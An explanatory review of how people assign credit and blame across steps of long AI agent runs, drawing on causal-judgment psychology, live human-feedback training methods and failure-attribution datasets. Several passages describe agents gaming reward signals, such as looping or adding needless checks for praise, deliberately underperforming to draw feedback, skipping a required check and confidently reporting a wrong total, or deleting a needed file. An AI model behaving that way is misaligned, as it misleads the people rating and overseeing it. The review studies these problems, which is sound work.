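*Revisiting causal pluralism* (Thanawala and Erb, 2024) tested a kind of case that resembles a skipped check. Anna puts a package without the required label on a conveyor belt. Brad turns on a scanner that would block it, but Clara unplugs the scanner and the package reaches the shipping dock. What Anna does is like misreading the dates. What Clara does is like skipping the comparison, since unplugging the scanner and skipping the comparison each remove a safeguard.

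Thanawala and Erb varied the order of the three actions. Participants considered Clara more of a cause than Anna when Clara acted last, and Anna more of a cause in the other orders. Thanawala and Erb argue that imagined alternatives don't easily explain this, because nearly all participants correctly said the package would not have arrived without Anna, even in the versions where her causal rating was low.

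Quillien and colleagues reply that an event can be necessary for an outcome and still correlate only weakly with it. If people often imagine Clara leaving the scanner plugged in, they imagine many cases in which Anna sends the package and it never arrives. By the same reasoning, a rater could know that the total would have been right without the misread dates and still blame a later step.

They fitted their model to Thanawala and Erb's data. In the best fit, the probability of leaving an event exactly as it happened was 0.92 for the first event, 0.71 for the second and 0.17 for the third. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for a rival model that adds a bonus for recent events. The rival model wrongly predicted that people would favor Clara when Anna acted first, Clara second and Brad last. In the imagined-alternatives model, people picture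 Brad never turning on the scanner in that case, which makes unplugging it irrelevant.

This support is modest. The correlations are based on eight average ratings. On a measure that accounts for the models' complexity, the lead over the rival model was only about 1.5 times its standard error.

In *Causal and Counterfactual Reasoning about Gradual and Abrupt Events*, Cheung, Leone and colleagues gave 164 people stories about money in which a sudden event and a gradual one both contributed to the result. Causal ratings shifted toward whichever event came closer to the result. But when participants completed a sentence about what could have gone differently, they mostly changed the sudden event, whether it came before or after the gradual one. This was a pilot study, and the difference between the two causes was not statistically significant in either order taken alone. Still, it suggests that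 asking raters "What should the agent have done differently?" may produce different answers from "Which step caused the error?"

Whether people favored sudden or gradual causes also depended on the subject. In an earlier study with 109 people, Cheung and colleagues found that participants rated sudden causes of environmental damage 5.45 out of 7 on average and gradual causes 4.53. For improvements in physical health, they rated the gradual cause higher, 6.00 to 4.21, perhaps because they expect fitness to build up slowly. A rater's expectations about how invoice errors normally arise could likewise affect their judgment more than the order of the steps does.

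A broken rule can also affect judgments more than order does. In a 2014 experiment by Reuter and colleagues, two people did the same thing one after the other, and participants tended to call the later person the cause. This preference almost disappeared if only the earlier person had broken a rule. So if the user had told the agent to confirm the date format before starting, raters might blame step 6 even though it came early.

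In *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026), none of the leading models predicted all of people's judgments about a realistic situation with uncertain causes, some close to the outcome and some distant.

### When one event leads to the next

The preference for late events is not universal. *Symptomatic Remission and Counterfactual Reasoning in Schizophrenia* reports that when healthy people choose which event in a story to undo to prevent a bad ending, they tend to pick the first, a pattern it calls the causal order effect.

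Earlier research had found a preference for the last event in sequences of separate events, and for the first event in sequences where one event leads to the next. Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, proposed that both preferences arise because people judge each event by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given everything that had already happened. Her four experiments with college students supported this explanation for both kinds of sequence.

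Suppose that before step 6, the invoice agent has a 90% chance of getting the total right. If it never compares totals with the ledger, misreading the dates at step 6 reduces that chance to zero and nothing afterward changes it, so step 6 gets all the blame. If the agent normally makes the comparison and usually catches such errors, the misreading might reduce the chance only to 70%. Skipping the comparison at step 37 then reduces it to zero, so step 37 gets most of the blame. The deletion at step 22 gets none in either case.

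A critic assigns credit in much the same way during training, but it may have learned from thousands of runs how often a misread date leads to a wrong total. A rater who sees one log has to guess, and a rater who wrongly thinks the deletion removed invoices will blame step 22 by the same reasoning.

### Actions and omissions

The agent made the deletion but skipped the comparison. Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019), in *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*, tested whether the difference between acting and failing to act affects causal judgments. In one of their stories, Ned's motorboat starts only if the motor is in the lock position. Ned either finds the motor unlocked and locks it, or finds it locked and leaves it alone. The boat then starts in both versions.

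Across three such stories, 806 people rated how much they agreed that the outcome happened because of what the person did or did not do. Agreement averaged 6.25 out of 7 for actions and 5.75 for inaction, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Both averages are well above the neutral point of 4, so people did treat inaction as a cause. These ratings concern causes and not blame, but earlier research that Henne and colleagues cite found that people also consider harmful omissions less wrong than harmful actions.

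One explanation is that actions transfer some kind of force to the outcome and omissions don't. Another is that people can more easily imagine an action not happening than an omitted action happening. To decide between these explanations, the researchers rewrote the stories so that a second condition would also have been enough to produce the outcome. Inactions then got higher ratings than actions. The force explanation doesn't predict this reversal, but the one based on imagination does, for the same reason that it predicts a preference for the earlier of two sufficient events. The preprint *Inaction Inaction* found the reversal with both "X activated Y" and "X caused Y to activate", so it doesn't seem to depend on the question's wording.

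These results suggest that raters will underestimate the importance of step 37 compared with an action that mattered equally. The underestimate could be larger in practice than in the experiment, because the stories stated that Ned left the motor alone, whereas a log may show only that the agent went on to write its report. To notice the omission, a rater has to know that a comparison with the ledger should have come first.

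The experiment doesn't show that people would blame step 22 for the wrong total, because Ned's action and inaction both affected the outcome, while the deletion did not affect the total. Raters who understand that may ignore the deletion. Step 37 was an omission, but it also came late, which should attract blame. No experiment described here shows which of these would influence raters more.

### The peak-end rule

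According to the peak-end rule, which Fredrickson and Kahneman proposed in 1993, people who look back on an experience judge it mainly by its most intense moment and its final one. How long it lasted hardly matters, which is called duration neglect. A user who rates a whole run may therefore be judging it by its peak and end rather than looking for a cause.

Coglode's *Peak-end Rule* describes a well-known experiment from the same year. Participants held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. They also held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more, but it ended a little less painfully, and people tended to prefer repeating it.

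In the simplest version of the rule, the rating is the average of the peak and the end. Suppose a user watches the invoice run live and feels neutral, 5 out of 10, at 38 of the steps. The deletion is a 1, and the confident final report is a 7 because the user doesn't yet know the total is wrong.

| | Average of all 40 steps | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|
| Final report feels like a 7 | 4.95 | 4 |
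| Final report feels like a 9 | 5.00 | 5 |

A more pleasing report raises the peak-end rating by a full point but the average over all steps by only 0.05. Adding another 40 neutral steps before the report would not change the peak-end rating, so training on such ratings would reward better final reports but not shorter runs.

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661) between the peak-end score and people's overall evaluation. The peak-end effect was stronger than the effects of the first moment and the least intense moment, and the effect of duration was close to zero.

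But the average of all moments predicted people's evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. These measures usually go together, since an experience with a very bad moment and a bad ending tends to be bad on average. The correlation therefore supports using the peak-end rule to predict evaluations, but it doesn't show that people ignore everything else. A correlation of 0.581 also accounts for only about 34% of the variation in evaluations.

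Tully and Meyvis, in a 2016 paper that Alaybek and colleagues cite, reproduced results that fit the peak-end rule but found evidence that other processes were behind them. They concluded that a moment doesn't count for more just because it comes last. In an agent's run, the final message could count for more because it contains the result the user wanted.

### Recency without primacy

A primacy effect is extra weight given to the first items in a sequence, and a recency effect is extra weight given to the last. In *All's Eco‐Friendly That Ends Eco‐Friendly (If Remembered as Such)*, Sörqvist, Skog and colleagues (2025) tested for both with imaginary shopping trips. In their first experiment, 32 people made three, five or seven choices between pairs of foods, then rated the trip's environmental friendliness from 1 to 9. Both foods in a pair had the same label. Most labels were yellow, for a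 moderate impact, but some trips began or ended with a pair labeled green or red.

Trips that ended with green got higher ratings than trips with the same foods and labels that began with green. Trips that ended with red got lower ratings than those that began with red. The first choice typically had no extra influence.

The researchers attribute the recency effect to memory, since participants remembered recent items better than older ones. Having participants solve arithmetic problems after every choice did not change the size of the effect. Filling a delay between the last choice and the rating with another task reduced both the effect and the memory advantage for recent items.

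Giving raters another task before they rate a run might therefore weaken the influence of its last steps. But if the task works by making the ending harder to remember, it won't help raters notice step 6. Letting them scroll back through the log seems more useful, although they may not do so.

Primacy occurs in some settings. Sörqvist and colleagues mention studies in which people preferred the first wine they tasted or were influenced more by early information about cars than by late information. Interruptions can also increase the influence of the first items when people evaluate products. So a user who follows an agent's work between meetings might form an opinion from its first few steps, while a user who watches without a break might rely more on the last ones.

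### Ratings of conversations

Conversations with chatbots are closer to agent runs than cold water or shopping trips are. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers exchange six messages each way with a chatbot. The crowdworkers marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end. Marks for later turns generally predicted the final rating more strongly, which the researchers call a possible recency bias.

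Giving the first turns less weight may be reasonable rather than a bias, because they were mostly greetings, which are weak evidence of a chatbot's quality. To establish a bias, the researchers would have had to place the same good or bad reply at different turns.

The study also compared rating turn by turn with rating whole conversations. For each method, the table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the chatbot that the researchers expected to be better. For the first two columns, people compared two chatbots directly, while for the others they rated one chatbot at a time and the researchers compared the scores.

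| Difference between the chatbots | Two chatbots, by turn | Two chatbots, whole conversation | One chatbot, by turn | One chatbot, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Size of the model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best in every case. The chatbot without training on dialogue often gave replies that made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that this was more obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation than to someone reading it afterward. Whole-conversation ratings can pick up faults that no single reply reveals, such as repetition. One example would be an agent's 81 messages saying that it is still waiting for an answer, since each could look acceptable by itself.

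Final turns also matter in task-oriented conversations. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) asked crowdworkers to rate 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Five workers rated each conversation, first judging three of the recommender's responses and then the whole conversation. A successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall rating more than the preceding turns did, though the researchers don't report how much more. When workers explained their ratings, 10.8% of the comments mentioned success in the last interaction.

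In this task, however, the last suggestion is often the conversation's result. If the film seeker accepts it, the conversation has achieved its purpose and deserves a high rating, regardless of how the earlier suggestions went. The last turn's extra weight could come from its position, its success, or outcome bias in how workers saw the rest of the conversation. The workers were also outsiders judging conversations between two people, so the study is only indirect evidence about users of AI systems.

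About 64% of the conversations that workers marked as inefficient still counted as satisfactory overall. The workers' comments suggest that extra turns mattered little if the person got a good suggestion in the end. This resembles duration neglect, but workers may instead have reasoned that finding a good film is worth a few more messages.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have placed the same error at different points in an agent's run and measured how people's ratings change. The harmless deletion in the invoice run would suit such an experiment because moving it doesn't alter the total. Moving the misread dates would be less informative, since a later misreading might affect fewer invoices. Researchers could put the deletion at step 5, 22 or 38, with either a right or a wrong total, and show each rater one of the six versions. They would need about 145 raters per version to have an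 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation between two versions.

### Salient steps and important steps

A step's salience depends on the rater, unlike its importance, which depends on its effect on the result. A researcher could measure salience by asking people to describe the run from memory and counting how many mention each step.

Unusual events are often salient. *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality* describes an experiment about a man who has a car accident on his way home. In one version he left work at an unusual time but took his normal route, and in the other he left at his normal time but took an unusual route. When participants imagined how he could have avoided the accident, they tended to change whichever detail was unusual. In another experiment, about a student's exam,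 people focused on unusual events only if the result was also unusual. If an agent normally gets its totals right, a wrong total might prompt users to look for something strange in the log, where the deleted file is the strangest event.

| Step | Likely to draw attention | Changes the total |
|---|---|---|
| 6, the misread dates | no, it looks like routine reading | yes |
| 22, the deleted and restored file | yes, it is sudden and unusual | no |
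| 37, the skipped comparison | no, it is an omission | yes |
| 40, the confident report | yes, it comes last and contains the result | no, it only passes on the error |

A step is likely to be both salient and important when it does visible damage that nobody repairs. If the agent had deleted the file, never restored it, and stopped because the invoices were gone, the most alarming step would also have been the decisive one. The deletion at step 22 would be important, regardless of the total, to a user who objects to deletion itself.

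A step's salience tends not to match its importance when an error produces no warning and its effect appears much later, or when the agent immediately repairs a frightening mistake. Developers can reduce this mismatch by highlighting important steps in the log, such as the first point where the agent's list of March invoices differs from the ledger. But highlighting also influences which steps raters blame. If the software highlights every deletion because deletions are easy to detect, raters will probably mention deletions more often, and a model trained on their judgments could learn to avoid deleting files while continuing to misread dates.

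## Experiments in which people train learning agents

Most people in the experiments on order and salience judged a sequence after it had ended. In other researchers' experiments, mostly from between 2006 and 2017, people trained simple agents live, pressing buttons to praise or criticize them while they played games or drove robots. The researchers knew what the agent was doing at each press, and some scripted its behavior to see how people's feedback would change.

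Live training requires a person to watch the agent the whole time, and developers of language-model agents have largely replaced it with reward models trained on comparisons of finished work and with automatic checks of results. But users still give live feedback when they interrupt a coding agent or click thumbs down in the middle of a run, and developers still have to work out what that feedback refers to.

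### How TAMER divides a button press

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). The trainer has one key for praise and one for criticism. The agent learns to predict how much praise each possible action would get, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't look further ahead, because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. TAMER therefore leaves most of the credit assignment to the trainer and only has to correct for reaction time.

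To do this, it assumes that each press refers to a single recent step and calculates the probability for each candidate. If a step began b seconds before the press and ended a seconds before it, then

credit = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

Here f is the probability distribution of human reaction delays, so the credits of all the steps add up to 1. Suppose that every delay between 0.2 and 2 seconds is equally likely, steps last half a second, and the person presses just as a step ends. Only 0.3 seconds of the latest step fall within this range, so it gets 0.3 / 1.8, or 17%. The three steps before it get 0.5 / 1.8 each, or 28%, and older steps get nothing. The agent then adjusts its predictions for these four steps in proportion to their credit.

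Knox and Stone tested this on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Steps lasted about 150 milliseconds, and the researchers assumed that trainers took between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds to react. A press at the end of a step gave that step no credit, because it had begun less than 0.2 seconds earlier. The step before it got 25% of the credit, and the two before that got 37.5% each. In Tetris, where the agent acted less than once a second, each press counted toward the latest action.

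Nine people used the method to train Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The other methods that Knox and Stone list cleared at most five lines per game by then. Some of them eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but only after thousands of games.

Knox and Stone assume that each press refers to a single step. They acknowledge that this won't always be true, but expect little harm because neighboring steps also get some credit. That is reasonable when the neighboring steps are a fraction of a second away, but a step of a language-model agent can easily last 15 seconds. With delays of 0.2 to 2 seconds, a press at a random moment would then give the current step 93% of the credit on average. If a user were reacting to something they read a minute earlier, the credit would almost always go to the wrong step.

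Allowing delays of up to two minutes would bring the right step into the window, but that step would get only about an eighth of the credit. Recording which part of the log was on the user's screen just before the press would probably help more.

### Waiting for the pins to fall

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, used a neural network to predict the trainer's feedback from the images of an Atari bowling game. They assumed that feedback came between 0.2 seconds (given as 0.28 in one comparison) and 4 seconds after the step it judged, with all delays in that range equally likely. At about 20 steps a second, each piece of feedback applied to roughly 76 steps.

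Deep TAMER also uses the credits differently. TAMER adds up its predictions for the recent steps, weighted by credit, and compares the total with the press. Deep TAMER compares each step's prediction with the press separately and minimizes

error = credit × (predicted feedback − actual feedback)²

A press worth +1 therefore pulls the prediction for every step in the window toward +1, and the credit determines how strongly.

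Nine people trained an agent for 15 minutes each, typically giving about 1,000 signals. Six of the nine agents ended up bowling better than their trainers. The trainers only had to recognize a good throw, which is easier than making one.

The researchers also tried a distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, which favors delays of around half a second. The agents learned less well, probably because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so the delay depended more on when the result became visible than on their reflexes. Their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the actions that mattered. The half-second distribution gives delays in that range only about 1% of the credit, while the uniform one gives them more than half. The comparison was small, with nine trainers in one group and eight in the other, but the explanation is convincing.

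In the invoice run, the agent misreads the dates at step 6, and the result becomes visible 34 steps later. If the user waits for the total, a window of a few seconds will not include step 6. Knox and Stone left tasks with delayed results or partly hidden behavior for future work.

Measuring brain activity could remove some of the uncertainty about reaction time. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reports that people who notice an error produce a characteristic electrical signal within about half a second. The signal would show when a rater noticed the error, but in a lengthy trajectory that may be long after the agent made it.

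### Rewards for the next action

TAMER and Deep TAMER apply each button press only to actions the agent has already taken. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) found that people training a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen also gave rewards to guide what it would do next. Thomaz and Breazeal then modified the robot to accept guidance as well as rewards, and in a second study its learning improved significantly on several measures. In their later work, people were less likely to use the evaluation channel for encouragement when they had a separate button for it.

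Suppose the invoice agent lists the folder's contents a second time and then opens the ledger. The user clicks thumbs up to encourage the agent to compare the totals next. A rule that applies feedback only to past steps would reinforce the useless listing and the opening of the ledger, but not the comparison.

Users of coding agents can type guidance, so they have less need to express it through ratings. Their interruptions still mix guidance with evaluation, so developers would often be wrong to treat every interruption as a complaint about the latest step.

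### The same action after different behavior

Researchers had generally assumed that a person's feedback on an action depends on the behavior they want to teach, regardless of how the agent has behaved before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption with online participants who trained a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. A "good" dog took the shortest permitted route, an "alright" dog took a longer one, and a "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares.

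Participants watched a dog on three walks and rated every move on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The researchers had scripted the dog's behavior, so the ratings didn't change it. Depending on the group, the first two walks were both good, both alright or both bad. The third was alright for every group, so everyone saw the same first move in that walk.

| First two walks | Average rating of the same move | Median rating |
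|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24.0 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 |

People tended to reward the move if the dog had previously been bad and to punish it otherwise. The bad group differed significantly from both the alright and good groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

The researchers conclude that people rate an action by its advantage, which is how much better it is than the agent's current behavior:

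advantage = expected result after the action − expected result of the agent's usual behavior

Suppose an invoice agent gets the total right 40% of the time if it guesses the date format, 60% if it checks one invoice, and 80% if it checks every supplier. Checking one invoice deserves praise while the agent nearly always guesses, because its advantage is 20 percentage points, but deserves criticism once the agent routinely checks every supplier, because its advantage is then −20 points.

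The results support only part of this account. When the dog is alright in all three walks, its behavior hasn't changed and the advantage is zero, but participants who saw this gave the lowest ratings. Perhaps they were annoyed that two rounds of training had achieved nothing. The experiment is good evidence that earlier behavior affects ratings, but weaker evidence for this formula.

Ratings of one version of an agent may therefore not apply to the next. A user who is used to wrong totals might give a thumbs up to any run with the right total, even if the agent skipped the ledger comparison. A year later, the same user might give the same run a thumbs down. A reward model trained on both ratings would get contradictory labels for identical steps, unless its input also specified which version the user was used to.

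People also give less feedback as training goes on. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, report that several TAMER studies found plentiful feedback early in training and very little later. They describe an experiment in which the agent deliberately performed worse whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent. Trainers then gave more feedback, but the resulting agent was worse. Silence can mean that a trainer is satisfied, tired or no longer watching. TAMER doesn't update its predictions when there is no feedback, so it avoids misreading silence but also ignores any approval that silence may indicate.

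### Letting the trainer choose how far back a reward reaches

MacGlashan and colleagues based a training rule called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on the advantage account. COACH uses a person's feedback directly as credit instead of learning to predict it. A positive signal makes recent actions more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and silence leaves their likelihood unchanged.

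In a test on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, the trainer could give −1, +1 or +4. COACH went back about 0.2 seconds from each signal to allow for the trainer's reaction time, then used eligibility traces to spread credit over the preceding actions, giving earlier ones less. For −1 and +1, the credit shrank by 5% per step and halved every 0.45 seconds. For +4, it shrank by only 0.01% per step and took almost four minutes to halve. The trainer could therefore use +1 to reward the most recent actions or +4 to reward a long stretch of behavior.

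The trainer used a reward of +4 to teach the robot to drive to a cylinder. The robot already knew how to follow a ball, so the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole sequence of turning, approaching and stopping. Afterward the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. It learned this and four other behaviors in under two minutes each, but with TAMER it learned only the three simplest. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how both methods worked, so the test doesn't show how well other people would use the different rewards.

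TAMER also made the robot unlearn behavior that the trainer was still rewarding. The trainer taught it to stay still near the ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER combined into one large reward. Later the robot stayed still when both the ball and the cylinder were present, and the trainer gave a single small reward. Because this reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying still, and the robot began to move. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to do it again.

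A rating form for long runs could offer a similar choice, with one button for the step on the screen and another for the whole run. This would narrow down which step the rater means without making them find its number.

Developers would still have to decide what the rating measures. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) consider ratings that measure an action's immediate benefit, its advantage, or whether it was the action the trainer wanted. They show that the original COACH can settle on a worse policy than it should, partly because it ignores how much the task discounts later rewards. They prove that a modified version converges with any of the three kinds of rating. But the proofs assume that the trainer uses the same kind throughout, and a real trainer may switch.

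### Praise as a message

A reward can be something for the learner to collect, like the food in the conditioning experiments, or a message that an action was right. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues designed a task in which these two interpretations lead to different behavior. People trained virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people rated every possible move separately, on a scale from −1 for a mild shock to +1 for treats.

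The researchers then added up the ratings for a six-move loop in which the dog walks along the path, turns back through the garden and returns to where it started. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20. A dog that treats praise as a message about what to do learns to stay on the path and go into the house, whereas a dog that maximizes total praise should keep repeating the loop, because each lap adds another 1.20 on average and entering the house ends the praise.

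People gave positive totals even though most of them thought dogs care about future praise. When asked, 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Only one participant rated the moves in a way that suited a dog trying to maximize its rewards.

The loop persisted, though less often, when 37 other people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. On the last day the dog walked the loop, and 24 people gave the loop a positive total reward. The average total was +0.67. People had gradually reduced their rewards for correct moves, but the rewards were still positive after the dog had behaved perfectly for two days.

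*People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports three further sets of experiments in which people showed a strong bias toward using feedback as communication. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues that feedback also works best when the learner treats it as communication. In one example, a mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences. If the student writes that way only to get praise, the habit should fade once the mentor stops reading the work, whereas a student who takes the praise as information about good writing has a reason to continue.

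But the message isn't always about the last action. In the first dog experiment, 17 of the 39 people rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. They seem to have been judging the dog's position rather than its last move. Similarly, a user might click thumbs up because the invoice folder looks tidy, even though the agent had just deleted a file it still needed.

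In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone call loops of this kind "positive circuits" and trace them to people's tendency to give more praise than criticism, which was also observed in MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*. TAMER avoids these loops by ignoring future rewards. Knox and Stone (2014) found that the problem shrinks, and sometimes disappears, if the task continues after the agent reaches its goal. This is probably because finishing then no longer cuts off the praise.

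An outcome reward doesn't create such a loop, because the whole run gets a single score. The problem could return if a developer added up ratings of individual steps. Suppose users give +0.2 to each check that looks sensible and +1 to a correct final report. An agent that makes ten unnecessary checks before reporting would score 3, while one that reports immediately would score 1. Averaging the step ratings or subtracting a penalty for each step would remove the reward for extra length.

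### Preferences between parts of runs

Comparisons raise the same question about what a judgment measures. Under the sum-of-rewards model, which Christiano and colleagues used, people prefer the clip whose steps earned more reward. Bradley Knox, one of TAMER's inventors, and other colleagues proposed an alternative in 2022. In their regret model, people prefer the clip whose decisions were closer to the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results,

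regret = value at the start − (rewards in the clip + value at the end)

The value at any point is the most reward that an ideal agent could still earn from there. If every decision in a clip is ideal, its regret is zero. The probability that people prefer clip B to clip A is

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret of B − regret of A))

Suppose a correct total is worth 3 points and a wrong one is worth nothing. An agent that misreads the dates can still correct the total by comparing it with the ledger, up to step 37, but it loses 0.5 points for the user's extra waiting time. The misreading then has a regret of 0.5, because an ideal agent could still earn 2.5 points after it. Skipping the comparison at step 37 has a regret of 2.5, because the agent can no longer earn those points. The models make different predictions about which clip people will prefer.

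| Better clip | Worse clip | Prefer the better clip, sum of rewards | Prefer the better clip, regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads the dates correctly | misreads them | 50% | 62% |
| after a misreading, makes the comparison and corrects the total | after a misreading, skips the comparison | 38% | 92% |
| reports a correct total | reports a wrong total that it can no longer fix | 95% | 50% |
| whole run with a correct total and no errors | whole run with both errors | 95% | 95% |

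The sum-of-rewards model predicts no preference in the first row because neither clip has earned anything yet. In the second row it even predicts that people will prefer skipping the comparison, since the correction takes time and its benefit comes after the clip ends. The regret model identifies both errors when they occur but predicts no preference about the final report, because by then the agent can't do any better.

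The two models agree on whole runs that start from the same point and don't involve chance. So the choice between them matters most when a developer shows raters short excerpts from a long run.

The regret and sum-of-rewards models differ even for whole runs when luck affects the outcome. If most suppliers write the month first and the agent has no way to check, guessing month-first has no regret even if the total turns out wrong, but the lost points lower the run's sum of rewards. The experiments on outcome bias suggest that people would rate the guess lower when the total is wrong, which the regret model doesn't predict. That model also doesn't predict the virtual-dog result, because the regret of a move doesn't depend on how the dog behaved on earlier walks.

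Knox and colleagues compared the models using people's choices between short clips of a vehicle making deliveries on a grid. The regret model predicted these choices better, and training with it produced behavior closer to what people wanted. Researchers can calculate exactly what an ideal agent would do in a game this simple, but not in a coding agent's tasks.

Instructions can change which model people follow. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues later found that showing people the quantities a model uses, training them to apply it, and rewording the question each had a significant effect in moving them toward that model. Instructions can also change live feedback. Li and colleagues told some of the museum visitors who were training a Super Mario agent that it would also learn from their facial expressions. These visitors tended to exaggerate their expressions, which made it easier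 to predict from their faces whether they were pressing the key for praise or criticism.

A developer could ask raters "Which agent made better choices with the information it had?" to learn about decisions, or "Which agent achieved more in this excerpt?" to learn about results. The formula for the reward model has to match the question. If raters answer the first question and the developer fits the sum-of-rewards model, the reward model may assign reward to the ledger comparison itself. An agent trained on it could then repeat the comparison for the reward, even after the total is right.

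## Studies in which experts name the step that caused a failure

In these studies, experts receive the complete record of a run they know has failed and name the step that caused the failure, whereas people who train an agent live react to what they see it do. Because the experts are looking for the decisive step, their labels don't show what a user had in mind when clicking thumbs down. Researchers mostly use the labels as an answer key for AI judges, and developers could use them to check whether a training rule assigns blame to the right steps. Both uses require experts to agree on which step caused the failure.

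Many of the runs come from multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents take turns. One might plan the work, another search the web and a third check the answer. A step in these runs is one agent's turn, and the experts usually name the responsible agent as well as the step.

### Competing definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, released Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Step t is decisive if

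Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at step t) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest gets the label. In the invoice run, that is step 6 and not step 37.

This definition is less exact than it looks, because the result also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps also become correct. Taken literally, that makes almost any mistake decisive. Suppose the agent had mistyped a folder name at step 3 and fixed it at step 4. Correcting step 3 and then doing everything else right would also produce the right total, so the label would go to step 3, which is earlier than step 6. In practice the experts avoided such labels by looking for the most serious mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues admit that severity can be "subtle and even subjective at times".

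*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Its collection, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier whose job is to catch such errors misses it two steps later, the verifier's step is labeled decisive, because the run could still have recovered until then. In the invoice run, the decisive step is step 37 if the user had asked the agent for a comparison with the ledger, and step 6 if nobody had.

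The formal version of this definition is stricter: failure is inevitable only when every feasible continuation leads to it. The agent skipped the comparison at step 37 but could still have made it at step 38 or 39, so by that standard failure became inevitable only with the report at step 40. Experts choose step 37 only if they also consider whose job the check was.

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) label a set of steps instead of one. A step belongs to the set if it was wrong given what the agent had seen so far, the agent didn't correct it later, and it contributed to the failure. It can belong even if correcting it would not have made the run succeed. They argue that failures often come from several errors together, and that annotators can't really test whether correcting one step would have made the run succeed, since they have neither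 a perfect replacement for the step nor a way to regenerate the rest of the run.

One study labeled 88 failed runs, which averaged only 7.3 steps, and found an average of 1.56 contributing steps per run and a maximum of 12. If every run had at least one, more than half must have had exactly one. The study's list of errors covers invented information, faulty tool calls and mishandled error messages. A skipped comparison is none of these, so step 37 would probably not count as an error.

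The table applies the three definitions to variations of the invoice run.

| Version of the run | Earliest step whose correction brings success | Point where failure becomes inevitable, given each step's job | All contributing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked for the ledger comparison | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The user asked for the comparison | 6 | 37 | 6 |
| Nobody asked for it, and the agent also entered an invoice twice at step 30 | 6, if everything after the correction goes right | 6 | 6 and 30 |

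In the last version, no step would be decisive under a strict reading of the first definition, because correcting either error alone leaves the total wrong.

Wang, Wen and colleagues show how much the definition matters in real runs. They had a language model reread 88 of the Who&When runs and find the earliest error that led to the failure. It chose the human-labeled step in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. When it chose an earlier step, typically three steps earlier, the agents' plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption that the labeled step acted on. The invoice agent might similarly have written "dates are month-first" in its plan at step 2.

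The 11 later choices cast more doubt on the human labels. The researchers checked all 11 by hand and found that in most of these runs, the agents had repaired the labeled mistake and failed because of a different one they never corrected.

They also searched the original logs and found that 25 of the 58 runs from a hand-built system ended with an answer that no agent had written. The model provider's content filter had blocked a request from the orchestrator, the agent in charge, and the surrounding software printed a final answer anyway. In 21 of these runs, the human annotators blamed another agent. That agent may well have made a mistake, but correcting it might not have prevented the crash.

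### Time, uncertainty and agreement

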